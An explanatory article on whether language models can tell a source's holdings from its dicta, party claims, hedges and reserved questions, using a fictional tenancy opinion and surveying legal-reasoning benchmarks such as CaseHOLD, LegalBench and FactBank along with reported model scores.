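# Whether AI systems can tell what a source decided from what it left open

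## What a text can decide, report or leave open

Court opinions, research papers and policy documents all mix statements that settle a point with statements that report someone else's view, remark on a matter that didn't need to be settled, or leave a question open. Trained readers learn to tell these apart, because a lawyer who cites a judge's passing remark as law can mislead a court even if the quotation is accurate.

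Many people now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize such documents and answer questions from them. A summary can misinform without inventing any facts if it gives a sentence the wrong standing. A faithful summary contains only what the source (the document the model works from) supports, and it keeps the strength and attribution of the source's claims. Much of the vocabulary for failures of faithfulness comes from law, where judges and scholars have argued for more than a century about which sentences in an opinion count.

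### An opinion about an email

Take a fictional case. A tenant named Hale wants to leave her flat. Clause 14 of the lease lets her end it by "written notice", and she sends an email. The landlord refuses to accept it and wins at trial, and Hale appeals. Three judges write a short opinion:

> (1) Hale emailed the landlord's manager on 1 March, and the manager opened the email that day. (2) The landlord says that tenants in the building have always given notice by letter. (3) The manager's reply may show that the landlord already regarded the lease as ending. (4) An email that the landlord's agent has opened is written notice under clause 14. (5) A text message would satisfy the clause too. (6) We do not decide whether an email that nobody opens would satisfy it. (7) A tenant who gives notice by email must make its purpose clear. We reverse the judgment for the landlord.

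Sentence (4) is the holding, the court's ruling on a point of law that it had to settle to decide the case. A holding binds later courts. Lawyers also call it the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio. LawProse's *Acknowledging dictum*, a lesson for legal writers, similarly defines a holding as a court's determination of law "pivotal to its decision". Sentence (5) is a dictum (plural dicta), a statement of law that was unnecessary to the decision, since Hale sent no text message. Dicta can persuade later courts but do not bind them, and LawProse advises lawyers that a dictum may be the best indicator of how the court would decide the next case.

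Sentence (1) is a finding, a factual conclusion that the court adopts. Sentence (2) is a party claim, which the landlord asserts and the court reports without adopting. The "may" in sentence (3) is a hedge, a word or phrase that limits how firmly a writer makes a claim. Sentence (6) is a reserved question, which the court raises and expressly declines to decide.

Deliberate ambiguity is wording that its writers leave open to more than one reading on purpose, often so that people who disagree can accept the same text. Sentence (7) looks like an ordinary rule, but it would be deliberately ambiguous if two of the judges wanted the subject line to announce the notice, the third thought the body of the message was enough, and they settled on "plain" so that all three could sign.

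Now a fluent summary:

> Hale claimed to have emailed the manager. Tenants in the building had always given notice by letter, but the manager's reply showed that the landlord regarded the lease as ending. The court held that emails and text messages are valid written notice under residential leases, whether or not anyone opens them, as long as the subject line makes their purpose plain.

Nearly every phrase in the summary comes from the opinion, but all seven points are wrong. The summary reports the court's own finding as Hale's claim. It states the remark about letters as fact, which is the error of adopting a party's claim. It drops a hedge by changing "may show" to "showed", and it presents a dictum as a holding by putting text messages after "the court held". The phrase "whether or not anyone opens them" answers a question the court reserved, and the subject line resolves a deliberate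 ambiguity in favour of two of the three judges. Finally, the summary applies a holding about clause 14 of one lease to residential leases in general, which is overgeneralisation, or restating a result more broadly than the source did. A tenant who trusted the summary and sent a text message that nobody opened would have no ruling to rely on for either point.

Scientists and officials have rough counterparts for most of these categories.

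| Court opinion | Research paper | Policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Main result | Rule ("must") |
| Dictum | Conjecture in the discussion | Recommendation or comment ("should") |
| Party claim | A rival's or earlier author's claim | A position from a consultation |
| Hedge | "may", "cannot exclude" | "where feasible" |
| Reserved question | Limitation, or a question for future work | A matter left to later rules |
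| Deliberate ambiguity | Uncommon; wording that all co-authors can accept | Compromise wording |

A court's holding and dictum correspond only loosely to a study's result and a report's recommendation. Nobody has to obey a research result, so the test for one is whether the study's own data support it. A recommendation may be the reason a policy report was written, whereas a dictum is by definition something the court could have left out.

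### Why lawyers dispute the labels

Judges very rarely identify the ratio of their own decisions, and when they do, their exact wording does not bind later courts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) count identifying the ratio among the hard problems for AI systems, because a ratio is an abstraction that the reader has to build and a program cannot simply find and copy a passage.

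Part of the difficulty is that a decision can be described at different levels of generality. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what the bottle was in law. It was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use and a thing capable of causing injury if made negligently. Each description yields a different holding from the same judgment. The court's reasoning usually supports one description over the others, but not always.

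The standard test is whether the proposition was necessary to the decision. *Black's Law Dictionary* defines a dictum as a comment "unnecessary to the decision", and in the 1890s the American scholar Eugene Wambaugh taught beginners to reverse a proposition's meaning and ask whether the court could still have reached the same decision. Hale would lose if sentence (4) were reversed, so it is a holding. Sentence (5) is a dictum, because reversing it would not change the result for her.

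Abramowicz and Stearns (2005), in *Defining Dicta*, think that this works for simple cases but soon breaks down in harder ones. They found only one major law review article from the previous fifty years devoted to a general theory of the distinction between holdings and dicta. Under their own definition, a holding consists of propositions "along the chosen decisional path or paths of reasoning" that the court actually decided, that rest on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment, and everything else in the opinion is dicta.

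Abramowicz and Stearns refer to paths to account for decisions that rest on alternative grounds. Suppose the judges in Hale's case had added that the landlord's reply waived clause 14 altogether. If either ground were reversed, Hale would still win on the other, so under Wambaugh's test both are dicta and the case has no holding. Judge Kozinski raised this objection against a colleague in a 2001 federal appeal. Abramowicz and Stearns count both grounds as holdings, because the court chose two paths to the judgment and completed each.

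English judges have reached a similar conclusion with less confidence. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), Devlin J said that if a judge gives two reasons for a decision, both bind, but that a judge may give a further reason without wanting it to bind. Later judges have to work out whether the earlier judge intended a reason to bind. In *Re Holmden's Settlement Trusts*, Lord Denning thought that where the House of Lords had given two reasons for a decision and later found one wrong, the decision was authority only for the correct one.

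The order of the reasoning can also matter. If a court finds that it has no jurisdiction and then rejects the claim on its merits, Abramowicz and Stearns treat the second step as dicta because the court had already resolved the case, even though the second step supports the same outcome.

Most hypotheticals give them little trouble, but one passage in their main example, *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), is a hard case. The medical school at Davis had set aside sixteen places out of a hundred for applicants from specified minorities. Justice Powell, in the opinion that Abramowicz and Stearns take as controlling, found this unconstitutional, and he also wrote that a plan like Harvard's, which treated race as one "plus" among many factors, would be acceptable. Nobody in the case had challenged Harvard. As a rule Abramowicz and Stearns class hypotheticals as dicta, since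 otherwise judges would have an incentive to invent the cases they most wanted to settle and to settle them without proper argument from the parties. They make an exception where the hypothetical is the other half of a test: if a quota fails and anything short of a quota passes, the court has drawn one line and described both sides of it. They read Powell that way, while conceding that a reader who sees the Harvard passage as a detour will call it dicta. (The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's own admissions programme in 2023, so the dispute is now historical.)

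Hale's judges could have ruled only on this one email. But Abramowicz and Stearns argue that needless breadth does not turn a holding into a dictum, because a court can nearly always rule more narrowly, and a ban on breadth would let later judges set aside almost any precedent on its facts. In their image, a court may draw one large circle around the facts before it, but it may not draw a small one and then add a second. By this test, sentence (5) is a dictum because the judges dealt with text messages separately. Oddly, the same point would have been part of the holding if they had written that any electronic message the landlord's agent has opened is written notice.

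A court can also leave a question open without saying so in a sentence like (6). Abramowicz and Stearns say that if a court decides the merits without mentioning whether the plaintiff had standing (the right to bring the claim), it has not decided standing, even if it seems to have assumed that the plaintiff had it.

Their scheme sorts propositions only after a reader has settled what the opinion asserts, a step they expressly set aside. A summariser has to do both at once. Rules also vary by jurisdiction. The Law Project's *Ratio decidendi and obiter dictum*, a guide to Australian law, includes a category of binding dicta from the High Court, though dicta are usually defined as non-binding.

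### Reasons or facts

These quarrels rest on an older one about which part of a precedent is binding. In *What About the Precedent*, Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) compare the two classic answers. They attribute to Lord Halsbury, an English judge, the view that the deciding judge's reasoning binds and that later courts should extract the legal test from it. Arthur Goodhart, who published his theory in 1930, held that the binding part is the facts the judge treated as material, together with the result.

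Under Halsbury's approach, a reader of Hale's case looks to the judges' reasons. If the judges cared about the opening of the email because notice exists to inform the landlord, that reason also applies to a message in a tenants' web portal. Under Goodhart's approach, the reader looks to the facts. Goodhart presumed that facts of "person, time, place, kind, and amount" do not matter unless the judge indicates otherwise, so the reader disregards Hale's name and the date but keeps the manager's opening of the email. The reader must then decide whether a portal message is the same fact under another description, which is the ginger beer problem again.

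Abramowicz and Stearns report two objections to Goodhart's theory. Julius Stone objected that facts have no single level of generality, and A.W.B. Simpson that only the judge's statement of legal principle makes a fact material. Goodhart replied that no method could make every precedent determinate. Lücke considers Goodhart's theory the best yet but finds both "material" and "facts" ambiguous. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* covers four weaknesses of relying on the judge's stated rule instead: the opinion may not state one, the rule may be too wide or too narrow, or several appeal judges may have stated unrelated rules.

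Halsbury's best-known remarks fit poorly with the position named after him. In *Quinn v Leathem* (1901), in a passage quoted in Alexi's *The law is not a logic but a code*, he insisted that general expressions in a judgment "are governed and qualified by the particular facts of the case", which is consistent with Goodhart's view. He also denied that a case can be cited for a proposition that merely seems to follow from it, because "the law is not always logical at all" (quoted in Neyers 2006, *Law's (Il)logic*). A reader who infers that text messages count because emails do is making the kind of inference Halsbury ruled out.

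Valvoda and colleagues tried to settle the matter with data from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained a classifier to predict which articles of the human rights convention the court would find violated. It received the facts of the new case, the outcomes of the earlier cases the judges had cited, and either the reasoning or the facts of those earlier cases. The earlier reasoning reduced uncertainty about the result by about 10% (0.31 nats, a unit of information), and the earlier facts reduced it by about 6% (0.18 nats). The paper's abstract gives 0.38 nats for the reasoning. For several articles, including the right to life, the earlier facts reduced uncertainty more than the reasoning did, but there were too few cases for a firm conclusion.

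This is only modest support for Halsbury, because the classifier used just the opening part of each text and the court has no formal doctrine of binding precedent. More fundamentally, a text can help predict a later result without having obliged the judges to reach it.

Some cases have no ascertainable ratio. Viscount Dunedin, dissenting in *Great Western Railway Co v Mostyn (Owners)* (1928), thought that where the ratio is unclear, a later court need not struggle to construct one and then be bound by it. A test that demands one correct holding for every opinion assumes that a ratio can always be found.

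### Why authors leave things open

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has given the leading defence of judges who decide little. Marquette University's *Minimalism and Its Limits* (2026) quotes his advice to justify the outcome while "leaving as much as possible undecided". In *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword*, Sunstein (1996) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A narrow ruling covers the case at hand and few others, and a shallow one avoids deep theory. Both save judges work and make their mistakes rarer and less serious. They also let a divided court act because, as Sunstein (1995) describes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, judges who would never agree on a principle can agree on a result and a low-level reason for it.

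The New Republic's *Playing It Safe* recounts how the US secretary of state barred members of the Communist Party from travelling abroad in the 1950s. The main question was whether the Constitution allowed the government to refuse them passports. The Supreme Court avoided that question and ruled only that the secretary could not impose such a ban without specific authority from Congress. A summary that called the case a victory for the constitutional right to travel would wrongly imply that the Court had decided a question it deliberately left open.

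Abramowicz and Stearns describe the drawback of narrow rulings as a loss of clarity, since people may wait years to learn what a rule covers. They would let the judge decide how broadly to rule.

*Statutes with multiple personality disorders* (Grundfest, 2002) argues that ambiguity helps legislators compromise. In the most refined cases, a statute credibly supports inconsistent readings, so legislators on opposite sides can each claim to have won. *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions* (Robinson, 2013) attributes ambiguity to weak incentives: Congress does not bear all the consequences of unclear drafting, so it does too little to prevent it. Each explanation could be true of different clauses, and the wording alone may not show which applies. The distinction matters less to a summariser, because picking one reading misreports the text either way. If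 the ambiguity was a deliberate compromise, though, the summary also wrongly presents one side as having won.

Drafters may also want someone else to decide later. Linna and Linna explain that words such as "reasonable" and "fair" give courts discretion. These words are vague, meaning that their boundaries are unclear, whereas ambiguous wording has two or more distinct readings. Diplomats have good reason to use both vagueness and ambiguity because they need the consent of governments with opposed interests. The textbook example is United Nations Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967. It calls for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with no "the" before "territories", and governments have disagreed ever since about whether that means all of them.

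### The source's uncertainty and the model's

Hale's judges left open whether an unopened email would be enough. That openness is a property of the source, and a model should be completely certain of it because sentence (6) is explicit. A model may also be unsure about something the source settles plainly, perhaps because the opinion is long or the wording unfamiliar. This uncertainty concerns the model's own answer, and researchers study it as calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct.

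Poor calibration and misreading a source are separate faults, though both can produce overconfident prose. The law of evidence illustrates the difference. Judges must reach a decision even when the evidence is thin. Linna and Linna describe how judges do this through the burden of proof, a rule about which side loses if a fact remains unproven, but doubt that language models can apply such rules, because a decision-maker has to know how sure it is and models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Summarising the finished judgment is a different task. If the court found a fact unproven, a summariser should report that without implying that the court found it false.

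People also confuse what a source decided with what it left open. In *Bakke*, Powell wrote that there was "virtually no evidence in the record" that the Davis programme was needed, or designed, to improve health care in underserved communities. In her 2003 opinion for the Court, Justice O'Connor wrote that Powell had concluded the programme was not geared to that goal. Abramowicz and Stearns call this a mischaracterisation and, judging by the words they quote, they are right. O'Connor, or whoever drafted the sentence, dropped Powell's qualification that he was describing the evidence in the record, but nothing suggests that she was badly calibrated in general.

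Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani distinguish two meanings of calling a legal text ambiguous, in a paper whose abstract appears in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). One is that the reader is unsure what the text means. The other is that readers as a group would disagree about it, however certain each of them feels, and researchers can measure that disagreement by asking enough people. A model with one confident reading of sentence (7) is like a single member of that group, so its confidence is not evidence that the judges agreed.

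The two uncertainties are easiest to confuse when a model declines to answer. Abstention is a model's statement that the source gives no answer, or that none of the answers offered is right. If a model is asked whether an unopened email ends the lease and replies "the court did not decide that", it has read the opinion correctly. If it replies "I am not sure", it may have noticed sentence (6), or it may have failed to follow the case. An experimenter who scores both replies as abstentions cannot tell which happened.

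## Tests of finding the holding in court opinions

Researchers who test language models on law often start with whether they can identify what a case held. The best-known test is CaseHOLD, which Lucia Zheng and colleagues published in 2021 and developers still run on new models. The best recent scores are close to 90%. They are good evidence that models can match a holding to a legal argument, but almost no evidence that they can tell a holding from a dictum, because the wrong answer choices are never dicta from the same case.

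### How CaseHOLD works

When American judges cite a case, they often add a few words in parentheses to say what it held, such as "holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store". Zheng and colleagues gathered more than 53,000 of these citations. For each one, they kept an excerpt from the citing opinion, blanked out the words in parentheses and listed five candidates for the gap. One is what the judge wrote, and the other four are holdings that judges attached to other citations. Demir (2026) explains in *Commit or Abstain?* that Zheng and colleagues picked the four whose wording was most similar to the judge's, up to a cap on similarity.

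Suppose a later judge cites Hale's case in a dispute about a faxed notice. The right option would be that an email opened by the landlord's agent counts as written notice. The wrong options would come from other cases. They might be that a fax counts as written notice under a building contract, or that a tenant who gives late notice owes another month's rent.

Some real items are easy. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) reproduces one whose passage discusses the Coast Guard's power to stop and search American vessels. All five options concern the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but only one mentions the high seas. The others cover topics such as forfeited property and strip searches of prisoners. Every model Arvin tested chose correctly, and Arvin points out that words like "vessel" hint at the answer.

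A harder item concerns the filed-rate doctrine, under which a regulated company may charge only the rates it has filed with its regulator. One option is that the doctrine does not apply when a claim would neither cause rate discrimination nor draw the court into a dispute over reasonable charges. Another is that "the doctrine does not apply in such circumstances". The models' answers split three ways. These two options could describe the same ruling, so a model might understand the law and still lose the point by guessing the wrong one.

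### The scores

Arvin ran eight models from three families: Meta's Llama 3.2, Amazon's Nova, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They ranged from 3 billion to more than 90 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model had to reason about the passage before answering and saw no worked examples. Within each family, the larger models did better.

GPT-4o came first with a macro F1 of 0.744, ahead of Nova Pro at 0.720. Macro F1 is calculated by scoring a model on each of the five answer letters, with the score falling when the model picks that letter wrongly or misses it, and then averaging the five scores. In Demir's later runs, macro F1 was almost identical to accuracy on this test, so GPT-4o probably got about 74% of the 5,314 questions right. Models that earlier researchers had trained specially on legal text scored between 0.708 and 0.770.

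All eight models gave the same answer to 2,165 of the questions and were right on 92% of them. Accuracy fell to 58% where the models split between two answers and to 40% where they split between three. Arvin suspects that the questions they disagreed on are more ambiguous or more complex, and the filed-rate item fits either description.

Since the opinions are public, a model might have seen the missing words in training. To check this, Arvin had GPT-4o mini replace the case names and citations in each passage with invented ones, which changed roughly a tenth of the text. GPT-4o's score fell only to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin finds this somewhat reassuring but does not call it conclusive.

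The newest scores are from October 2026, when Demir ran ten mostly low-cost models on the full test. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.2% and Perplexity's pplx-decider scored 88.1%. Pplx-decider is a decision model, which is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The other eight ranged from 67.4% for GPT-4o mini to 84.9% for Liquid AI's d1-ultra. Demir did not test the leading labs' most capable models, so a higher score may be possible.

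Demir also repeated the anonymisation test on 406 items and added two variations. One shows the model the passage without the citation to the case in question, and the other shows it only that citation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Original passage | Invented names and citations | Citation removed | Citation alone |
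|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

In the last column, Gemini picked the right holding about three times in four without seeing any of the argument. Clues in the citation may explain some of this, since a name beginning "In re" often signals a bankruptcy case, but Gemini scored more than 50 percentage points above guessing, which suggests that it has learned a good deal of case law. Demir concludes that models have learned the cases but do not depend on that knowledge, and the small losses in the middle columns support this conclusion.

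*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) supports the same conclusion for six small models. Each was right on 73% to 83% of the CaseHOLD questions it answered. In a counterfactual test on items with an identifiable precedent, no model changed more than 22% of its answers, and one changed none. With only 30 items per model, the margins of error are wide.

### What the answer choices leave out

In *Thomson*, a report on a model built at Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) count the use of genuine holdings for all the wrong options as a strength of CaseHOLD. They argue that this prevents a model from succeeding by matching surface patterns. The Coast Guard item suggests that a model sometimes can succeed that way, but they are right that genuine holdings are harder to dismiss than invented ones would be.

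The same choice means the test can't measure whether a model separates holdings from dicta. A CaseHOLD question about Hale's case would never offer both the option about text messages and the option about emails, so a model that treated every statement of law in an opinion as binding would lose no marks. Demir's version with the right answer removed has the same limit, because the substitute is another holding from a different case.

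A more basic limitation is that the model never sees the cited opinion. It reads a later judge's argument and predicts how that judge described the earlier case. This skill is useful for drafting a brief, but it is different from reading an opinion and working out what the court decided.

The answer key depends on that later judge too. If a judge writes "holding that" in front of a dictum, CaseHOLD counts the dictum as the correct holding. Judges do misdescribe precedents, as Justice O'Connor did with Powell's remarks about the evidence in *Bakke*. It is hard to say how often this happens in CaseHOLD without reading the cited opinions.

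Researchers in this field use the word "holding" more loosely than lawyers do, which causes some of the confusion. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) instruct a model to extract the "holding sentence" from an excerpt from a legal brief. They define it as a sentence that states a general legal rule, standard or test, and they list words such as "must" and "requires" as strong signs of one. If a brief said that a text message is written notice and cited Hale's case, the model would extract that as a holding sentence, even though the court's remark was a dictum. The definition is reasonable for identifying what a lawyer cites a case for, but it would be a poor guide to what the case decided.

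### Labels for the parts of an opinion

Other tests give the model the opinion itself. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks from 40 contributors. In one, a model reads a paragraph from a US appeals court decision and labels it as facts, procedural history, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or decree (the court's order). These labels help a reader find the reasoning, but they don't separate holdings from dicta. Sentences (4) and (5) in Hale's case, for example, both state rules, so they would get the same label.

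Chen and colleagues tested recent models on the task's 367 paragraphs and averaged the results with those from eleven other tasks, including CaseHOLD and bar exam questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, about 78%, but that average is a poor measure of how well it sorts paragraphs.

Another LegalBench task, SCALR, comes a little closer to testing whether a model can tell a holding from a dictum. The model reads the question that the US Supreme Court agreed to decide in a case and picks the matching holding from five statements. The question states what the Court had to settle, which is half of what a reader needs to identify a dictum. But the wrong options are again holding statements worded like the right one, so the model has no dictum to reject.

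Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, work sentence by sentence and on a much larger scale. They collected about 2.9 million sentences from the US Supreme Court and Texas criminal appeals, used language models to label each sentence's role, and manually reviewed labels that looked doubtful. The roles are fact, issue, rule/law/holding, analysis, conclusion and other. The guidelines put nearly every sentence that refers to a rule, law or holding in the rule/law/holding class, whether the court is making the rule, quoting it from a statute or mentioning it in passing.

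The examples that Wang and colleagues give annotators show that these roles differ greatly from the lawyer's distinction between holding and dictum. Their example of "analysis" is a remark that sanctions against some attorneys "would have been appropriate" if new procedural rules had been in force during the appeal. The rules were not in force, so the remark is almost certainly dictum. Their example of "conclusion" is that the trial court was wrong to put a certain issue to the jury, which might well be part of the holding. A classifier could therefore label all 2.9 million sentences correctly without identifying which ones are binding.

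The human check on these labels found high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement might have been lower if the annotators had needed to separate holdings from other statements of law, because lawyers argue a lot about that distinction. Wang and colleagues also found that models labelled sentences much better when prompted to reason step by step.

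Larger models have not always done better with finer categories. Held and Habernal (2025), in *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, compared Flan-T5 and Llama 3 with RoBERTa, an older type of model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. With either prompting or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), the larger models did not outperform a classifier of the older type that had been pre-trained on legal text. Flan-T5 appeared in 2022 and Llama 3 in 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models.

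*Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (Habernal and colleagues, 2022) uses an earlier scheme that sorts arguments in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights by type. One class covers arguments from the court's own precedents, and another covers the "margin of appreciation", the discretion that the court allows to states. A third, application to the concrete case, covers the step where judges decide whether the facts satisfy a legal condition. These labels describe the kind of argument the judges make, and the outcome could depend on an argument of any kind, although a reader looking for a ratio would probably start with the third class.

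Chen and colleagues describe Material Facts, a private Thomson Reuters test that is close to Goodhart's theory that a precedent binds through its material facts. The model is given an issue and a headnote (an editor's summary of one point of law). It has to list up to five facts that the court relied on to decide the issue, leaving out background, procedural history and legal conclusions. Because an editor has already chosen the point of law, the model doesn't have to find it among the opinion's other remarks.

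None of these schemes could easily be extended to dicta by adding a label. A reader can usually recognise a rule or a statement of fact from the sentence alone, but whether a rule is a holding depends on the rest of the case. If Hale had sent a text message and no email, sentence (5) would be the holding and sentence (4) the dictum, even though their wording would be the same. Even a very good model cannot make this distinction reliably if it labels sentences one at a time.

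### What later courts did with a precedent

Researchers have also tested whether models can tell how a later court treated an earlier case. Lawyers check this with commercial services called citators, which flag precedents that other courts have overruled, criticised or declined to follow. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) drew 239 citations from a 2018 study in which Hellyer had corrected the citators' labels by hand. In nearly all of them, the later court treated the precedent negatively. The models read the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the precedent, then labelled that treatment.

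Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on a coarse scheme of five labels, with 79.1% correct. GPT-5-mini did best on a detailed scheme that distinguishes, for instance, "criticized" from "questioned", with 67.7%. These scores are less impressive than they look because one label is so common. "Limited or distinguished" is an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 citations, so a program that always gave it would score 65% on the coarse scheme. A program that always answered "distinguished" would score 55% on the detailed scheme, slightly more than the open model Qwen3 scored.

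Some of Gemini's mistakes mattered. It missed nine of the thirty citations in which a later court had overturned the precedent or noted that it was no longer good law. The leading model never correctly identified seven of the labels in the detailed scheme. Some of those failures matter little, since even lawyers may not care whether a court criticised a case or only questioned it, and about a fifth of the citations have more than one acceptable label. Demir and Canbaz also left out citations on which Hellyer thought experts could reasonably disagree. This makes the answer key less ambiguous, but it removes the citations where the scope of a precedent is most likely to be in doubt.

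To distinguish a case is to say that its holding does not cover the new facts, so this task does involve what the earlier court decided. But the model only has to recognise the later court's view of that holding, which judges often state outright. Judges can also avoid following an inconvenient statement by calling it a dictum, and neither labelling scheme has a label for that.

In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models whole opinions from 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the majority in the later case explicitly overruled the earlier one. The median opinion was more than 17,000 words long, and the texts included concurrences and dissents, so a model had to distinguish the Court's decision from the views of judges who wrote separately.

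In the first of three tasks, the model had to name every case that the opinion overruled. In the second, it had to say whether the opinion overruled a particular case, and the right answer was always "true". In the third, the two cases were swapped, and the model had to say whether the earlier one had overruled the later one, which is impossible. The model could answer "unknown" in the last two tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

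| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.9 | 11.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

Some wrong answers in the first task named only one of several overruled cases, and a few named a case that did not appear in the opinion at all. Others named a case that the opinion merely mentioned. This error is the most relevant here, because the model treated something the Court discussed as something it decided.

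Zhang and colleagues argue that the models rely on shallow logic, since the third task needs only the dates of the two cases. That seems right about the third task, but the second is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case 73% of the time, but when given the name and asked to confirm it, it did so only 42% of the time and answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs. Supplying the name is unlikely to have made the model worse at interpreting the opinions. More likely, the wording of the question or the option to answer "unknown" led it to withhold a judgment. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 real overrulings.

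Older opinions were harder. GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82% of pairs from 1954 onwards and in 35% of those from before 1882, though only 17 pairs are that old. All five models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. An explicit overruling is about the plainest decision a court can announce, so a model that misses one in a long opinion will probably have more trouble with a dictum, which judges seldom label as such.

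### The missing direct test

A direct test would give a model a court opinion and ask which of the opinion's statements of law are holdings and which are dicta. A short search of preprints in December 2026 turned up no such test, in the United States or elsewhere. The search did not cover law journals or the wider web, so one may exist.

Several projects outside the United States come close to testing this. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests based on the work of Korean judges, describes establishing the *ratio decidendi* of earlier decisions as integral to judging. In the corresponding task, however, a model picks the relevant cases from a list, which it could do without identifying the ratio of any of them. A British project, *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (2024), used GPT-4 to extract eight kinds of information from each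 judgment, including the claims made and the "essential reasons for the decision". Essential reasons are close to a ratio, but the scheme has no category for the tribunal's inessential remarks on the law, and employment tribunals do not bind later courts.

*LAR-ECHR* (2024) uses European Court of Human Rights judgments in which annotators have distinguished the judges' arguments from the parties'. Its target passages are those where the judges begin to apply the law to the facts, after setting out each side's arguments. This test, too, covers reasoning that matters to the result and does not compare it with reasoning that doesn't.

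Researchers could build a direct test from existing methods. For a LegalBench task on recognising definitions, Guha drew the non-defining excerpts at random from the same Supreme Court opinions as the definitions. Researchers could draw holdings and dicta from the same opinions too, so that a model could not succeed by matching subject matter. They could also write pairs of short opinions like Hale's, with identical statements of law and different facts, and check whether the model's answer changes when the holding does.

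The hard part of such a test would be writing the answer key. Invented cases can be simple enough for lawyers to agree on, but then they leave out alternative grounds, broad rulings and other situations in which holding and dictum are hard to tell apart. For real opinions, researchers could collect later decisions that label an earlier statement a dictum, as American judges often do in a parenthesis after the citation. But judges have an interest in using that label, because it frees them from following the statement, so lawyers would still have to check it against the earlier opinion.

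## Tests of who is making a claim

Telling a party's claim from a court's finding should be easier than telling a dictum from a holding, because writers usually mark a borrowed claim with words such as "the landlord says". Recent models do this well when one sentence names the speaker and the question is simple, but much worse when they have to work out who the speakers are. In a long judgment, the words that identify the speaker may be several sentences away from the claim, so tests on single sentences don't reliably show how well a model will do there.

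### One sentence, two points of view

FactBank, which Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky published in 2009, is a collection of news text in which annotators recorded who is committed to which claims. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, explain the scheme with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The sentence mentions two events, the saying and the phasing out. Annotators label both events from the author's point of view, then label the phasing out from the company's point of view as well.

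| Event | According to the author | According to Trurit Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| said | True | (no label) |
| phasing | Unknown | True |

The author vouches only for the fact that Trurit spoke. The other labels are "false", "probably true" and "probably false", so the scheme also captures hedges. Researchers call the right-hand column nested belief because the company's view appears inside the author's report. Nesting can go deeper, as when a newspaper reports a spokesperson's account of what officials think.

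Sentence (2) in Hale's case has the same structure. The judges affirm that the landlord said something about letters but leave open whether it is true. The bad summary of the opinion stated the remark as fact, in effect assigning the landlord's label to the judges.

Murzaku and Rambow tested seven models on 280 FactBank sentences without training them on the task. They built two systems. In the unified system, the language model finds the events, identifies the sources and assigns the labels in one pass. In the hybrid system, a smaller program that they fine-tuned finds the events first, and the language model then identifies the sources and assigns the labels. The table gives F1 scores for five of the models. Wrong and missed answers both lower the score, and an answer counts as correct only if the source, event and label all match.

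| Model | Unified, all labels | Hybrid, all labels | Hybrid, author's view | Hybrid, nested belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.1 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.2 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| o1 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 68.7 | 73.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.1 | 58.8 | 66.0 | 19.9 |

The best earlier system, fine-tuned on FactBank, scored 69.5 on all labels and 76.6 on the author's view. Three of these models beat it on both measures. No model scored above 25.3 on nested belief.

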